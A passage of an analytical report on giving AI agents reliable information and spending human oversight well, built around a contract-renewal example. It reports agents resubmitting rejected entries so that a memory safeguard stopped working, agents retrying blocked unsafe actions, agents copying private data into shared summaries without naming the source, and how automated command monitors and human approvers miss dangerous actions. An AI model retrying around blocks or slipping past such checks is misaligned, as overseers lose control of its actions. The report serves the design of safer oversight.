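The search caused much of the problem. Ten records contained only 41% of the evidence that the answers needed, and the model could not search again. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose to 68.0% with 50 records and 75.9% with 100, and its score on disagreeing sources rose to 55.2% with 50. A real agent that could keep searching would probably do better still, so the low scores don't show that agents can't resolve a contradiction once they can see it. The three weakest models gained little or nothing from the extra records, perhaps because they couldn't make sense of so many at once.

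Lee and colleagues also included 87 questions that the records could not answer. In the four experiments, these come closest to testing whether a model notices that a fact is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 65.5% of them as unanswerable with ten records and 72.4% with 50. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a lower overall score, recognised 87.4% with ten records but 74.7% with 50. Extra records may sometimes make a model less likely to recognise that a question is unanswerable, because it is more likely to find something that looks like an answer.

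Even these questions are easier than the renewal agent's problem, because each one tells the model what to look for.

The tests included two GPT-5.6 models, two Gemini models and six open-source ones, but no Claude or GPT-6 models. GPT-5.6 Luna also graded all the answers, including its own, and came second. Of the four experiments, only the one by Zhao and colleagues included Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 family, so it isn't yet clear whether the newest models have also improved at handling old memories or conflicting documents.

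### Do instruction files fill the gaps?

A team can write down what an agent needs to know instead of relying on the agent to notice what is missing. Many developers keep an instruction file that their coding agent reads when it starts work. The file might give the command that runs the tests or list folders the agent should leave alone.

Developers seem to look after these files fairly well. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) studied 2,303 of them from 1,925 software projects and found that developers maintain them through frequent, small additions. Grudin's argument about incentives would explain why they take more care than salespeople do with a CRM, since the developer who corrects the file often benefits on their next task. But additions don't remove old instructions, so a file edited yesterday can still contain one that became wrong a year ago.

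It is less clear whether the files help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with and without them. Files generated by a language model slightly lowered the share of tasks that agents solved, and files written by developers raised it only a little. Using the files also raised costs by more than 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions, which gave them extra work.

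A coding agent can learn a lot about a project by reading its code, so a file that describes the code adds little. An instruction file for the renewal agent could be more valuable, because it could record the firm's unwritten rules about discounts. But the finding that agents follow instructions is good news only if the instructions are up to date.

General instructions to be careful can make agents more cautious without helping them notice missing information. Zhao and colleagues added a line telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search gave a count of two records, the earlier agents went ahead in 9% of runs with this line, compared with 54% without it. When the search returned one record and no sign of a second, the line made most agents more reluctant to act, but by about the same amount whether or not a second record existed.

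### The manager that lost its own handbook

An agent also has to keep using its instructions months after it first read them. Luna, an agent that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, failed to keep using rules it had written itself. In April 2026, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to open the shop, choose the stock and hire staff. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

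*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had created an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the employee handbook had disappeared from Luna's working memory. The employee's lateness continued until people at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit.

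Even then, Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna agreed to a dismissal after a member of Andon's staff told it about previous warnings and prompted it further. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to Stan, Luna itself had been issuing warnings for months, so it had apparently lost track of those too.

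Andon Labs was open about this. Its blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), calls the dismissal "a single event" and one "where we had to remind her to act". In another passage, quoted in Pirate Wires (2026), the company writes that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

The company gains from publicity, and an AI that fires people attracts it. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. The admission that Luna needed reminding is more credible than the claim that it made the decision, because the admission makes the product look worse. Asking an agent whether an employee is still a good fit also strongly hints at the expected answer. Since Luna changed its recommendation after more prompting, nobody can tell how much it was using its own judgment rather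 than following its owners' lead.

Luna's is only one case, but it shows that an agent can lose context even when it wrote the rule itself and nobody withheld anything. Luna could find the policy once somebody told it to look. In Project Vend, the agents likewise had no reason to look up the law on onion contracts until an employee mentioned it.

People who work together often learn such reasons without trying. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the dismissed colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". A manager who worked in the shop would have heard the staff complain, or had to open the shop alone on a busy morning. Luna had security cameras, email and a phone line, but didn't work alongside the staff.

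### One mistake, a thousand customers

Different people make different mistakes, which limits the damage. Suppose ten account managers each handle 100 renewals, and each has a 10% chance of working from last year's price list. On average, 100 of the 1,000 offers will be wrong. An agent that handles all 1,000 renewals with the same 10% chance of using the old list will also get 100 wrong on average, but it will get all 1,000 wrong one time in ten and none wrong the rest of the time. If the managers' mistakes are independent, the chance that they get every offer wrong is one in ten billion.

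The managers can also catch one another's mistakes, because someone with the new list may see a colleague quote the old price. A second agent is less likely to catch the first one's mistake if both read the same records. When Zhao and colleagues hid the second record, models from two different companies nearly always went ahead. If a firm had used one to check the other's work, the checker would usually have approved the mistake.

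But a mistake that affects every offer is easy to find. If a tenth of the offers are wrong, a person who checks ten at random has about a 65% chance of seeing an error. If the agent has used the old price list for all of them, checking one offer is enough, and correcting the list fixes the other 999. So replacing ten managers with one agent could make this kind of error less harmful, as long as somebody checks an offer before the agent sends them all.

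Unrecorded discounts are much harder to catch by checking a sample. Each promise is a separate fact that only one account manager may remember, so finding one doesn't show which of the other 999 customers expect a lower price.

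## How can agents get reliable information without relying on staff diligence?

Software can do much of the work of keeping an agent informed, as long as the facts leave a trace outside one person's memory. When a contact leaves a company, there is usually such a trace, and software can check for it shortly before the agent sends an offer. A discount promised over lunch leaves no trace, so the firm has to either make sure that promising a discount creates a record or ask someone who was there.

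| Measure | Evidence | Finds a departed contact? | Finds an unrecorded promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording facts as they happen | Measured in hospitals | Sometimes | Yes, if the promise goes through the firm's software |
| Storing a source and a last-checked date | Mostly practitioners' advice | No, but shows which entries to doubt | No |
| Expiry periods | Advice and arithmetic | Prompts a check | No |
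| Checking again before acting | Tested on simulated operations | Yes, if the check looks outside the CRM | No |
| Dependency tracking | Tested on small, artificial cases | No, but finds what else to doubt | No |
| Asking for confirmation | Proposal | Sometimes | Yes, if the person remembers and says so |

### Recording facts as they happen

*Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared handwritten blood glucose records with the meters' automatic uploads for 4,391 readings at Royal Melbourne Hospital. The meters uploaded every result to a server from September 2019. Until the hospital introduced electronic records in August 2020, nurses also copied results by hand onto the paper chart that doctors used. Nurses left 7.4% of the readings off the chart, wrote the wrong value for 13%, and recorded a time that was more than five minutes out for 36%. More than half of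 the wrong values were far enough out that they could have affected treatment.

The nurses had no obvious reason to hide a glucose reading, so incentives probably don't explain these errors. People make mistakes when copying by hand even with the right number in front of them. *Man vs machine in emergency medicine* (Skyttberg, Chen and Koch, 2018) reports a smaller gap in completeness for vital signs such as pulse, at 98% with automatic recording and 95% with manual recording. Speed differed more, with automatic readings reaching the record in 0.6 minutes and manual ones in 7.7.

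A firm could treat discounts in a similar way by letting account managers offer special prices only through a quoting tool that writes each price into the CRM as it produces the quote. Managers would then record a discount by offering it, with no extra effort. A manager can still promise a discount informally and mean to send the quote later, so the tool works best if customers know that only a written quote counts.

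Conversations are harder to capture than meter readings, because software has to interpret what people meant. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. Doctors reviewed 356 drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained something that nobody had discussed. They judged that 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

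Doctors are supposed to catch these errors, but they left unchanged 15% of the notes that had editing data. They may not have been careless, since about two-thirds of the reviewed drafts had no problems. The drafts also date from 2024, and newer tools probably make fewer mistakes. The time saved is modest. A study cited in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* found that doctors spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. A firm that extracts promises from calls should therefore keep the relevant transcript passage next to each promise, so that a person or another agent can check it.

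Staff may reasonably object to being recorded. A recording that contains a promised discount also contains everything else the account manager said that day, and the firm could later use it to judge their performance. A quoting tool collects far less information. A firm that records calls could keep only the passages about prices and commitments, and promise not to use them for discipline. Aviation's confidential reporting system suggests that staff need to find such protections credible, which is harder when their employer holds the recordings.

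Automatic capture also costs money to install. Hazara and colleagues mention that different systems are difficult to connect and that a device may attach a reading to the wrong patient. A call recorder could likewise attach a promise to the wrong customer.

### Where a fact came from and when somebody last checked it

The last-modified date that most CRMs show is a poor guide to whether an entry is right, so engineers often go by the date when a system last successfully loaded its data. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026) recommend this in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*. A price that has stayed the same for months then doesn't look stale, and a broken update process can't go unnoticed. This is sensible advice for data that one system copies from another. But a successful copy of the CRM at midnight shows only that the agent has the latest version, not that a contact listed in it still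 works for the customer.

The renewal agent therefore needs a third date for each important field, showing when a person or system last checked it against the outside world. Maria's entry might show that her name came from the contract signed in March and that a web search confirmed her job on 20 November, but that her phone number has not been checked since March.

Software should record these dates automatically. People can fake them, as the staff in Grudin's case did, and agents can get them wrong. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked language models to repeat the version number of a record they had just seen. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number in 43.7% of its requests, although several others nearly always copied the number correctly.

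Reliable dates also help stop a data supplier's older file from overwriting an account manager's correction. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that rejects an outdated entry if somebody has since saved a newer one, even if the outdated entry comes from a more authoritative source.

Agents sometimes inadvertently bypassed this rule by resubmitting an outdated entry after the system rejected it. Because the second attempt started after the correction, the system no longer treated the entry as late. With three of the five models tested, this defeated the protection in every such case. The remedy is probably to record when somebody observed the fact and keep that date through every retry. The manager's entry would then take precedence over the supplier's file, however many times the software tried to load the file.

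### How long should an entry stay valid?

Once each field has a last-checked date, the firm can decide how long to trust its value. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran give the example of a price that rises from $49.99 to $59.99 while an agent continues to quote the old one. They suggest blocking pricing data if the last successful load was more than 24 hours ago, so that the agent replies that it has no current price. This limits how old the data can be, but the agent could still quote the wrong price if the price has changed since the last load.

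The right period depends on how fast the field changes and how much staleness the firm will accept. Suppose a share *r* of entries go wrong each year, at a steady rate, and each check finds and fixes every error. The chance that an entry has gone stale *t* years after a check is 1 − (1 − *r*)^t. To keep this at or below a chosen level *s*, the firm needs

(1 − *r*)^t ≥ 1 − *s*.

Taking logarithms gives *t* ln(1 − *r*) ≥ ln(1 − *s*). Since ln(1 − *r*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the longest acceptable interval is

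*t* = ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 − *r*).

With the 27% annual rate from the Radius check and a limit of 5%, *t* is 0.163 years, or 59 days. The table applies the formula to other fields. It uses Radius's rates for the first three fields and the top of a vendor's range for names. A firm should replace these rates with its own.

| Field | Wrong after a year | Longest interval for 1% stale | For 5% | For 10% |
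|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact still in the job and reachable | 27% | 11 days | 59 days | 122 days |
| Phone number | 16% | 21 days | 107 days | 220 days |
| Email address still in use | 10% | 34 days | 177 days | 1 year |
| Person's name | 2% | 181 days | 2.5 years | 5.2 years |

A single expiry period for the whole CRM would therefore waste effort on names or leave contacts unchecked for too long.

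The formula limits the chance that a record is stale at the end of the interval, the relevant measure for an agent that always acts just before a contract ends. A firm that only wanted to keep the average chance across its database below 5% could use an interval about twice as long.

For renewals, it is better to check each contact once, a week before the offer, than to check at regular intervals. Checking every 59 days, or about six times a year, would take a manager with 500 contacts about 258 hours a year at five minutes per check. Checking once before each offer takes 42 hours, and the chance that the contact leaves between the check and the offer is only 0.6%. An agent could do many of these checks itself by searching the web.

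The quality of the check then matters more than its timing. Of 1,000 contacts last confirmed a year ago, about 270 will have left. A check that finds 90% of them misses 27, while only about six more will leave in the final week. A check that only looks for bounced emails could miss 180, because two-thirds of the invalid contacts in the Radius check still had a working address.

### Why no interval recovers an unrecorded promise

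The formula assumes that a check makes an entry correct again. That is reasonable for Maria's job, because software can compare the CRM with a public profile. But a check can't find an unrecorded discount, because the CRM, the contract and the web look the same whether or not the account manager promised it.

Let *u* be the share of customers with a promise that no system contains, and suppose that promises and departures are independent. The chance that the agent has both the right contact and the right price is then (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)^t, and the longest acceptable interval becomes

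*t* = ln((1 − *s*) / (1 − *u*)) / ln(1 − *r*).

If 3% of customers have such a promise, the 59-day interval shrinks to 24 days, because the promises use up most of the 5% allowance. If 6% have one, *t* is negative, so no interval is short enough. Even if the agent checked every record one second before sending the offers, 6% of the offers would have the wrong price.

### Checking again just before acting

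Optimistic concurrency control, a standard database technique, stops an agent from acting on a record that has changed since the agent read it. The software notes the version of each record the agent reads. When the agent is ready to act, the software checks that none of them has changed and carries out the action in the same indivisible step. If any record has changed, the agent has to start again with the new data.

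*Global Coherence* (2026) points out that the list has to include everything that influenced the decision, not just the record the agent is about to change. For a renewal, that means the price list and any support tickets the agent read, as well as the customer's entry. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that applies the same idea to agents' tools and holds back irreversible actions until the check has passed.

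Zheng and colleagues tested how well such checks work on sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or giving somebody access to a system. They changed the data after the agent had read it but before it acted. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others were harmless, such as an update to an audit number. They compared three approaches on a real database:

- With no check, every harmful change led to an unsafe action.
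- A check for any change to the record stopped all the unsafe actions, but also blocked the action after 80% of the harmless changes.
- A check of the specific conditions that made the action safe stopped all the unsafe actions and blocked none of the harmless cases.

The third approach has a serious weakness. When the researchers tested it on five dangers they had deliberately left out of the conditions, such as an expired approval, it missed all five every time. The check for any change caught three of them.

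For a renewal, the conditions might be that the contact is still listed, the price matches the current price list and nobody has already sent an offer. The agent could then go ahead even if somebody had corrected a typing error in the notes, whereas a check for any change would stop it. But neither approach would catch the promised discount, because the promise doesn't change any record.

These checks also compare the agent's information only with the CRM. If Maria has left and nobody has updated her entry, the CRM will still list her as the contact and the check will pass. The agent therefore has to check an outside source too.

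How the software explains a refusal also matters. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe actions and then let the agents decide what to do next. When agents were told only that the record had changed, and were shown a possibly outdated copy of it, they tried the unsafe action again 48% of the time. When they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was, they tried it again 1.6% of the time. The models in this experiment were small, so stronger ones might respond better to a vague refusal.

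The checks add little computing time, as each one in the main test typically took less than a millisecond. Most of the work is deciding which conditions to check and keeping them up to date. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran suggest that people extract the conditions from policy documents in advance and link each one to its source passage, so that someone can review the condition if the document changes. Staff still have to do this, but one policy may apply to thousands of customers.

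Some actions need less checking than others. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran argue that whether an action can be undone is a better guide to this than how much money is involved. In their example, a $50,000 internal accounting entry that the firm can reverse is safer to automate than a $200 payment it can't get back. By the same reasoning, the renewal agent could save draft offers freely and run the strictest checks before sending one.

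### Following a changed fact to what depends on it

A change to one fact can make many others outdated. If Maria, a customer's contact person, leaves her job, the contact name on file is wrong and a draft offer addressed to her needs rewriting. A note that the customer prefers phone calls may also be wrong. Dependency tracking stores the links between facts so that software can find what a change affects.

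Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, explain their version with the example of a hotel booking. An agent notes that a hotel has rooms free on 10 January, concludes that it is suitable, and decides to recommend it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out that night.

1. The system already holds links showing that the first note supports the conclusion and that the decision used the conclusion.
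2. A language model compares the new information with the existing notes and classifies each relationship, for example as an update, a contradiction or a duplicate. It finds that the new information replaces the note about free rooms.
3. The system marks that note as "superseded" but keeps its text.
4. It follows the links. The conclusion becomes "needs verification" and the decision becomes "historical only". A similar note that doesn't depend on the free rooms stays active.
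5. When someone asks a question, the system favours active notes. If the question assumes a fact that is out of date, the system adds a correction to the agent's instructions.

In the renewal example, Maria's departure would mean replacing her name as the contact, treating the preference for phone calls as doubtful and withdrawing the draft. The contract length would stay active because it doesn't depend on who signs.

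Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 artificial cases with three questions each. It got three of the 300 questions wrong, while the best alternative got 29 wrong. The whole advantage came from questions based on an outdated fact. Questions of this kind also misled the models that Chao and colleagues tested.

The last step seems to matter most. Without it, the system got 50 of those 100 questions wrong instead of three. Without the step that follows the links, it made 11 errors across all the questions, which was not significantly different from three (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old notes, and the agent could usually see most of them along with the new information, so it had little need to follow links. Following them could help more in a large CRM, but this experiment doesn't show this.

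The test also left out the hardest part of the job, because the researchers supplied the links. In Li and colleagues' harder tests, agents had to declare their sources. Agents sometimes copied private information into a shared summary without saying where it came from, and none of the nine systems handled any of these cases correctly. Relying on agents to declare their sources therefore creates much the same problem as relying on staff. It would be safer for the software to log everything an agent reads before it writes a conclusion, although many of the resulting links would point to records that didn't affect the conclusion.

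The system made 400 extra calls to a language model over the whole test, compared with at most 100 for the alternatives. A method that used fewer calls, in which a model rewrote old notes, answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly because the rewriting had erased the earlier facts. A firm would need those facts if a customer asked why last year's offer went to Maria.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) proposes applying the same idea to answers that agents save and reuse. In one example, a user asks how many accounts were linked to a particular account during March, according to the records on 1 March. The answer is 343. On 10 March somebody corrects an error in the data, and later an agent wants to reuse the saved answer in a fraud report.

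The correction could make the answer wrong by adding a 344th account, and a system that checked only the original 343 for changes would miss this. Zhang therefore wants the system to record everything the answer could depend on, including the versions of the data and the model, and to label the answer fresh, possibly stale or undecidable. The system may withhold the "fresh" label from an answer that is still correct, but should never apply it if something the answer depends on has changed.

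This research agenda reports no experiments. The main drawback would be unnecessary rechecking. If the system recorded that every renewal offer depended on the whole price list, a change to one product's price would mean rechecking every offer, even those that don't include that product.

### When agents write the records

Agents that keep records can save staff a lot of work, but their mistakes can spread. Suppose an agent mishears a call and enters "customer accepts list price" in the CRM. The following year, another agent reads the entry and repeats it in a summary. When that agent later finds both records, their agreement looks like confirmation, although both come from the same misheard call.

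One practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described a coding agent whose memory became corrupted. The agent behaved strangely until staff cleared its memory and reloaded the code.

Li and colleagues built a system that checks the source and dates of an agent's new entry, and whether the entry conflicts with existing records, before other agents can rely on it. For example, if an agent records that an order qualifies for a refund, the system blocks the refund until the entry passes these checks. If an entry later turns out to be wrong, the system withdraws the conclusions drawn from it and flags any action that it can't undo.

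In 24 simulated refund cases, agents using this system never made a harmful refund with any of the five models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, they completed every case correctly, while agents using a competing system completed half and caused harm in a quarter. But on a broader set of 90 tasks, the two systems performed about equally well with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed the tests around the failures their system is meant to prevent, so the results show that the method can work but not how much it would help an ordinary firm.

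If a customer says "fifteen" but the transcript has "fifty", even a careful system can't detect the error. The renewal agent should therefore give its own notes less weight than a signed quote, and count two notes from one call as a single source.

### Treating silence as unknown

A missing record can be informative if people follow a consistent rule about what they leave out. In the Melbourne study, nurses left 153 of 378 ketone results off the chart, and all 153 were normal. They seem to have recorded mainly the results that mattered. But a blank meant a normal result only if a nurse had done the test, and the researchers could tell which tests had been done only because the meters kept a separate record.

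A firm without a second record should store a missing answer as "unknown". For a special discount, the CRM could record "yes", "no, confirmed by the account manager on 3 March" or "unknown". The agent can then treat a confirmed "no" differently from a field that nobody has filled in. Changing an "unknown" to a "no" requires asking somebody a specific question, such as "Have you agreed any price with this customer other than the list price?" The question should also allow the answer "not sure".

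Every question takes attention, so Zhang proposes asking only when the expected benefit is greater than the harm from the interruption. For the discount, let *u* be the chance of an unrecorded promise, *q* the chance that the manager remembers and admits it when asked, *L* the loss from sending the wrong offer, and *c* the harm from interrupting the manager. The agent should ask if *uqL* > *c*.

If *u* is 3%, *q* is 80% and asking takes $3 of the manager's time, asking is worthwhile when a wrong offer would cost more than $125. These numbers are invented, and counting only the manager's time understates the cost of a question, because people become less attentive when they receive many.

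If the manager answers "no", the chance of a promise falls from 3% to 0.6%, but only if the manager has read the question. If the manager clicks "no" out of habit, the field wrongly changes from "unknown" to "confirmed", and later agents will have less reason to ask again. A missing reply should therefore leave the field as "unknown".

The agent could also ask the customer. Before sending a binding offer, it could write that it plans to renew at the list price and ask whether the customer has agreed to anything different. Customers who were promised a discount have a strong reason to reply. If 30 out of 1,000 customers have a genuine promise and 50 others claim one, the managers would answer at most 80 questions instead of 1,000. Each question would be about a specific claim, such as "Did you promise 15%?", which is easier to answer than an open question about everything they have agreed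 to. However, the message may encourage customers to ask for discounts that nobody promised them.

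## How should oversight use limited human attention?

A person adds most to an agent's work when they know something that isn't recorded in any system, such as a promise made over lunch, and much less when they reread what software has already checked. A firm should therefore ask its account managers few questions, mostly about facts that only they know, and test whether the answers prevent real mistakes. It also shouldn't rely on one team for every safeguard, because an overloaded team can neglect all of them at once.

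### When three safeguards fail together

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 renewals. A wrong offer reaches the customer if the CRM entry is stale, nobody reports the problem, and the account manager approves the offer anyway. Three rates from earlier sections can illustrate these steps: 27% of contacts in a database went stale in a year, hospital staff left 64% of familiar problems unreported even in the best case, and testers in a coding experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Because these rates come from different settings, they can't predict the result for a real sales team.

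If the failures are independent, the expected number of wrong offers is

1,000 × 0.27 × 0.64 × 0.864 ≈ 149.

Now suppose an overloaded team causes all three failures. The accounts it has no time to update are also the ones it doesn't report on and approves without reading, so all 270 offers based on stale entries go out. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a firm with much better safeguards.

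| How often the three safeguards fail | Wrong offers if failures are independent | Wrong offers if one cause produces all three |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, 64% and 86.4% | 149 | 270 |
| 10% each | 1 | 100 |

A shared cause increases errors less than twofold at the first firm but a hundredfold at the second. A director who multiplied three 10% failure rates together would expect one wrong offer but could get a hundred.

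Most teams are probably somewhere in between. If a team is overloaded for a tenth of its renewals, each safeguard might fail 55% of the time on those renewals and 5% on the rest. The average failure rate is still 10%, but about 17 wrong offers go out, nearly all during busy periods. A firm that measures its safeguards should therefore look at busy and quiet weeks separately.

The two cases also need different remedies. If the failures are independent, halving any one of the three rates halves the number of wrong offers, so the firm can start with whichever is easiest to halve. That is probably the rate of stale entries, since software can check whether contacts have left. If the failures share a cause, halving the careless approvals might prevent no errors, because the remaining ones could still cover every account with a stale entry. The firm would do better to add a check that doesn't depend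 on the same team.

Anthropic's test gives some evidence that human and automated checks tend to miss the same dangerous commands. Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands past its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%) and did equally well early and late in a session. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. If the failures were independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. Some dangerous commands are probably hard for both software and people to recognize. Anthropic built the check and chose the commands, so the 89% may overstate the check's accuracy, but that wouldn't explain why the testers and the software tended to miss the same commands.

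In that test, a person reviewing whatever the software let through would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110. The testers had no information that the software lacked, but an account manager who remembers promising a discount could catch a mistake that no automated check would find.

### How many actions should a person review?

Sending more actions to a person for review can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 possible actions by a coding agent. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the software sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, each extra request lowered the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a limit of 25 requests therefore reached that minimum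 at the 65th.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the software sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way, and Turan says it isn't evidence about real people. The best shares are also much too high for most firms, because Turan chose hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 needed a person's approval or deserved blocking outright. When nearly all actions are harmless, most requests use up reviewers' attention without preventing harm.

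A manager overseeing the renewal agent has to choose which customers' offers to read carefully. Suppose 100 of the manager's 500 customers account for 60% of the money at risk from wrong offers. If the manager reads those 100 offers carefully and catches 80% of the errors, that protects 48% of the money. If the manager instead reads all 500 and catches 30% of the errors, that protects only 30%. These numbers are invented, but a firm could estimate its own from the value of its contracts and how often each manager gives discounts.

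*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes software that predicts how tired a reviewer is and uses this to decide what to send them. It did better than methods that assume constant human performance, but the tests used only simulated reviewers. A daily limit on requests would be cruder but much easier to introduce.

Real accidents also suggest that too many prompts do harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, someone who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script is approving whatever code the script contains.

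The evidence suggests that breaks help tired reviewers only modestly. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport baggage screeners whose detection rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell faster the longer they continued. Protected time should prevent this kind of decline, and it also keeps sales calls from interrupting a review. But rest alone won't be enough, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

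### What happened when hospitals redesigned their alerts

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on different designs for drug alerts. Twenty-two studies checked patients' charts to see whether the doctor changed the prescription. In these, doctors accepted 39% of the advice that arrived in pop-ups and 62% of the advice that came in other ways. In four of the seven alternatives to pop-ups, the software alerted a pharmacist, who could discard the alert or raise it with the doctor. Two used fax or post, and one let doctors start a review themselves.

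Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only change that seemed to help. Doctors did not appear more likely to accept alerts that were ranked by severity, offered a one-click correction or required a reason for an override. But Hussain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ranking increased compliance, so it may work in some hospitals.

They suggest three reasons for the pharmacists' success. Pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts, they are more tactful than an on-screen warning in large red capitals, and doctors are used to consulting them. The filtering probably matters most for a firm with an agent, because it would save the account manager's attention. But seven alternatives is a small number, and the pharmacists mostly dealt with matters such as antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney problems. Doctors may accept advice on those subjects more readily, whoever gives it.

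The review also shows that the measured acceptance rate for alerts depends heavily on the method. One group of researchers found a rate of 18% when they counted clicks in the pop-up and 47% when they checked charts for later changes. Counting clicks misses cases where a doctor dismisses an alert but reduces the dose an hour later, while checking charts includes changes that the doctor would have made anyway. Clicks can also overstate compliance. In another study that Hussain and colleagues cite, doctors who overrode an alert by promising to monitor the patient had left evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases. A firm should likewise check whether the offer changed instead of relying on which button the manager pressed.

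A newer review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, is more favourable to alerts in general. Of the 69 studies it covers, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. This is consistent with the high override rates, because an alert can improve prescribing even if it changes only a few orders in every hundred. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, so the overall figure is probably too optimistic. Alerts about allergies improved prescribing in all four studies that tested them separately, but alerts about drug interactions did so in only five of ten.

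All four studies of passive alerts, which appear on the screen without demanding a response, found an improvement too. None was a randomised trial, but passive alerts take so little attention that a firm could reasonably try them for minor problems.

An alert's early success can fade. One hospital began alerting doctors who ordered drugs that can be dangerous for people with Parkinson's disease. According to *Reducing the receipt of contraindicated medications in patients with Parkinson disease*, patients received such drugs at nearly half the previous rate for the first three months, but the reduction was much smaller over the following nine. Pharmacists were also more involved in the first three months, so doctors tiring of the alert may not fully explain the change. Anyone who judged the alert by its first three months would have overestimated its value.

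### Who should answer, and what should they see?

Sending each question to someone able to judge it can be hard because the people with the relevant knowledge don't always have good incentives. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from the actions they approve. In the renewal example, the account manager knows about the promised discount but may want to hide it, while a colleague in finance has no reason to hide it but no way of knowing about it. The firm can ask the manager what the customer expects to pay and have somebody else decide whether to honour an unauthorised price. Questions about unusual contracts, like the one for onions in Project Vend, should go to a lawyer.

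The form of the question matters too. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, so a firm might ask managers to approve the terms of a renewal and let the agent handle the emails and database updates that follow. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. Before showing a manager a draft at full list price, the agent could ask "What price does this customer expect?", which the manager can't answer by clicking "yes". But people may dislike designs that make them think harder, so the firm should keep such questions for the renewals that matter most.

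Some software already lets people do more than approve or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon Web Services product with two kinds of request, one where the person confirms an action and another where they can change its details or add context before it goes ahead. The second is better suited to an unrecorded discount, because the manager can enter the 15%. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

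Reviewing related actions together can also save attention. If a manager sees ten renewals side by side, an offer at twice the usual price will stand out, but one that is missing a discount won't, because an offer at list price looks like the others.

### What if nobody answers?

If the manager is on holiday when the agent asks, refusing to act can cause problems, even though it seems like the safe default. One randomised trial in the review of 69 studies tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a certain antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. The trial ended early because the alert delayed antibiotic treatment that some patients needed and led doctors to stop warfarin by mistake. The review does not class these consequences as harmful to patients, but a similar delay could easily have harmed them.

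For a renewal, the best default depends on how much time is left. Three weeks before the contract ends, the agent can wait and ask a second person. On the last day, waiting could cut off the customer's software, so the agent could instead extend the existing contract for 30 days at the current price. That keeps the service running and gives the manager time to come back. It is safer than sending the offer or doing nothing, because the firm can still correct the terms.

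When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This stops the agent from trying indefinitely, but it gives the hardest decisions to someone who may not have looked at the session for an hour. A summary of what the agent was trying to do and why the check blocked it would help that person catch up.

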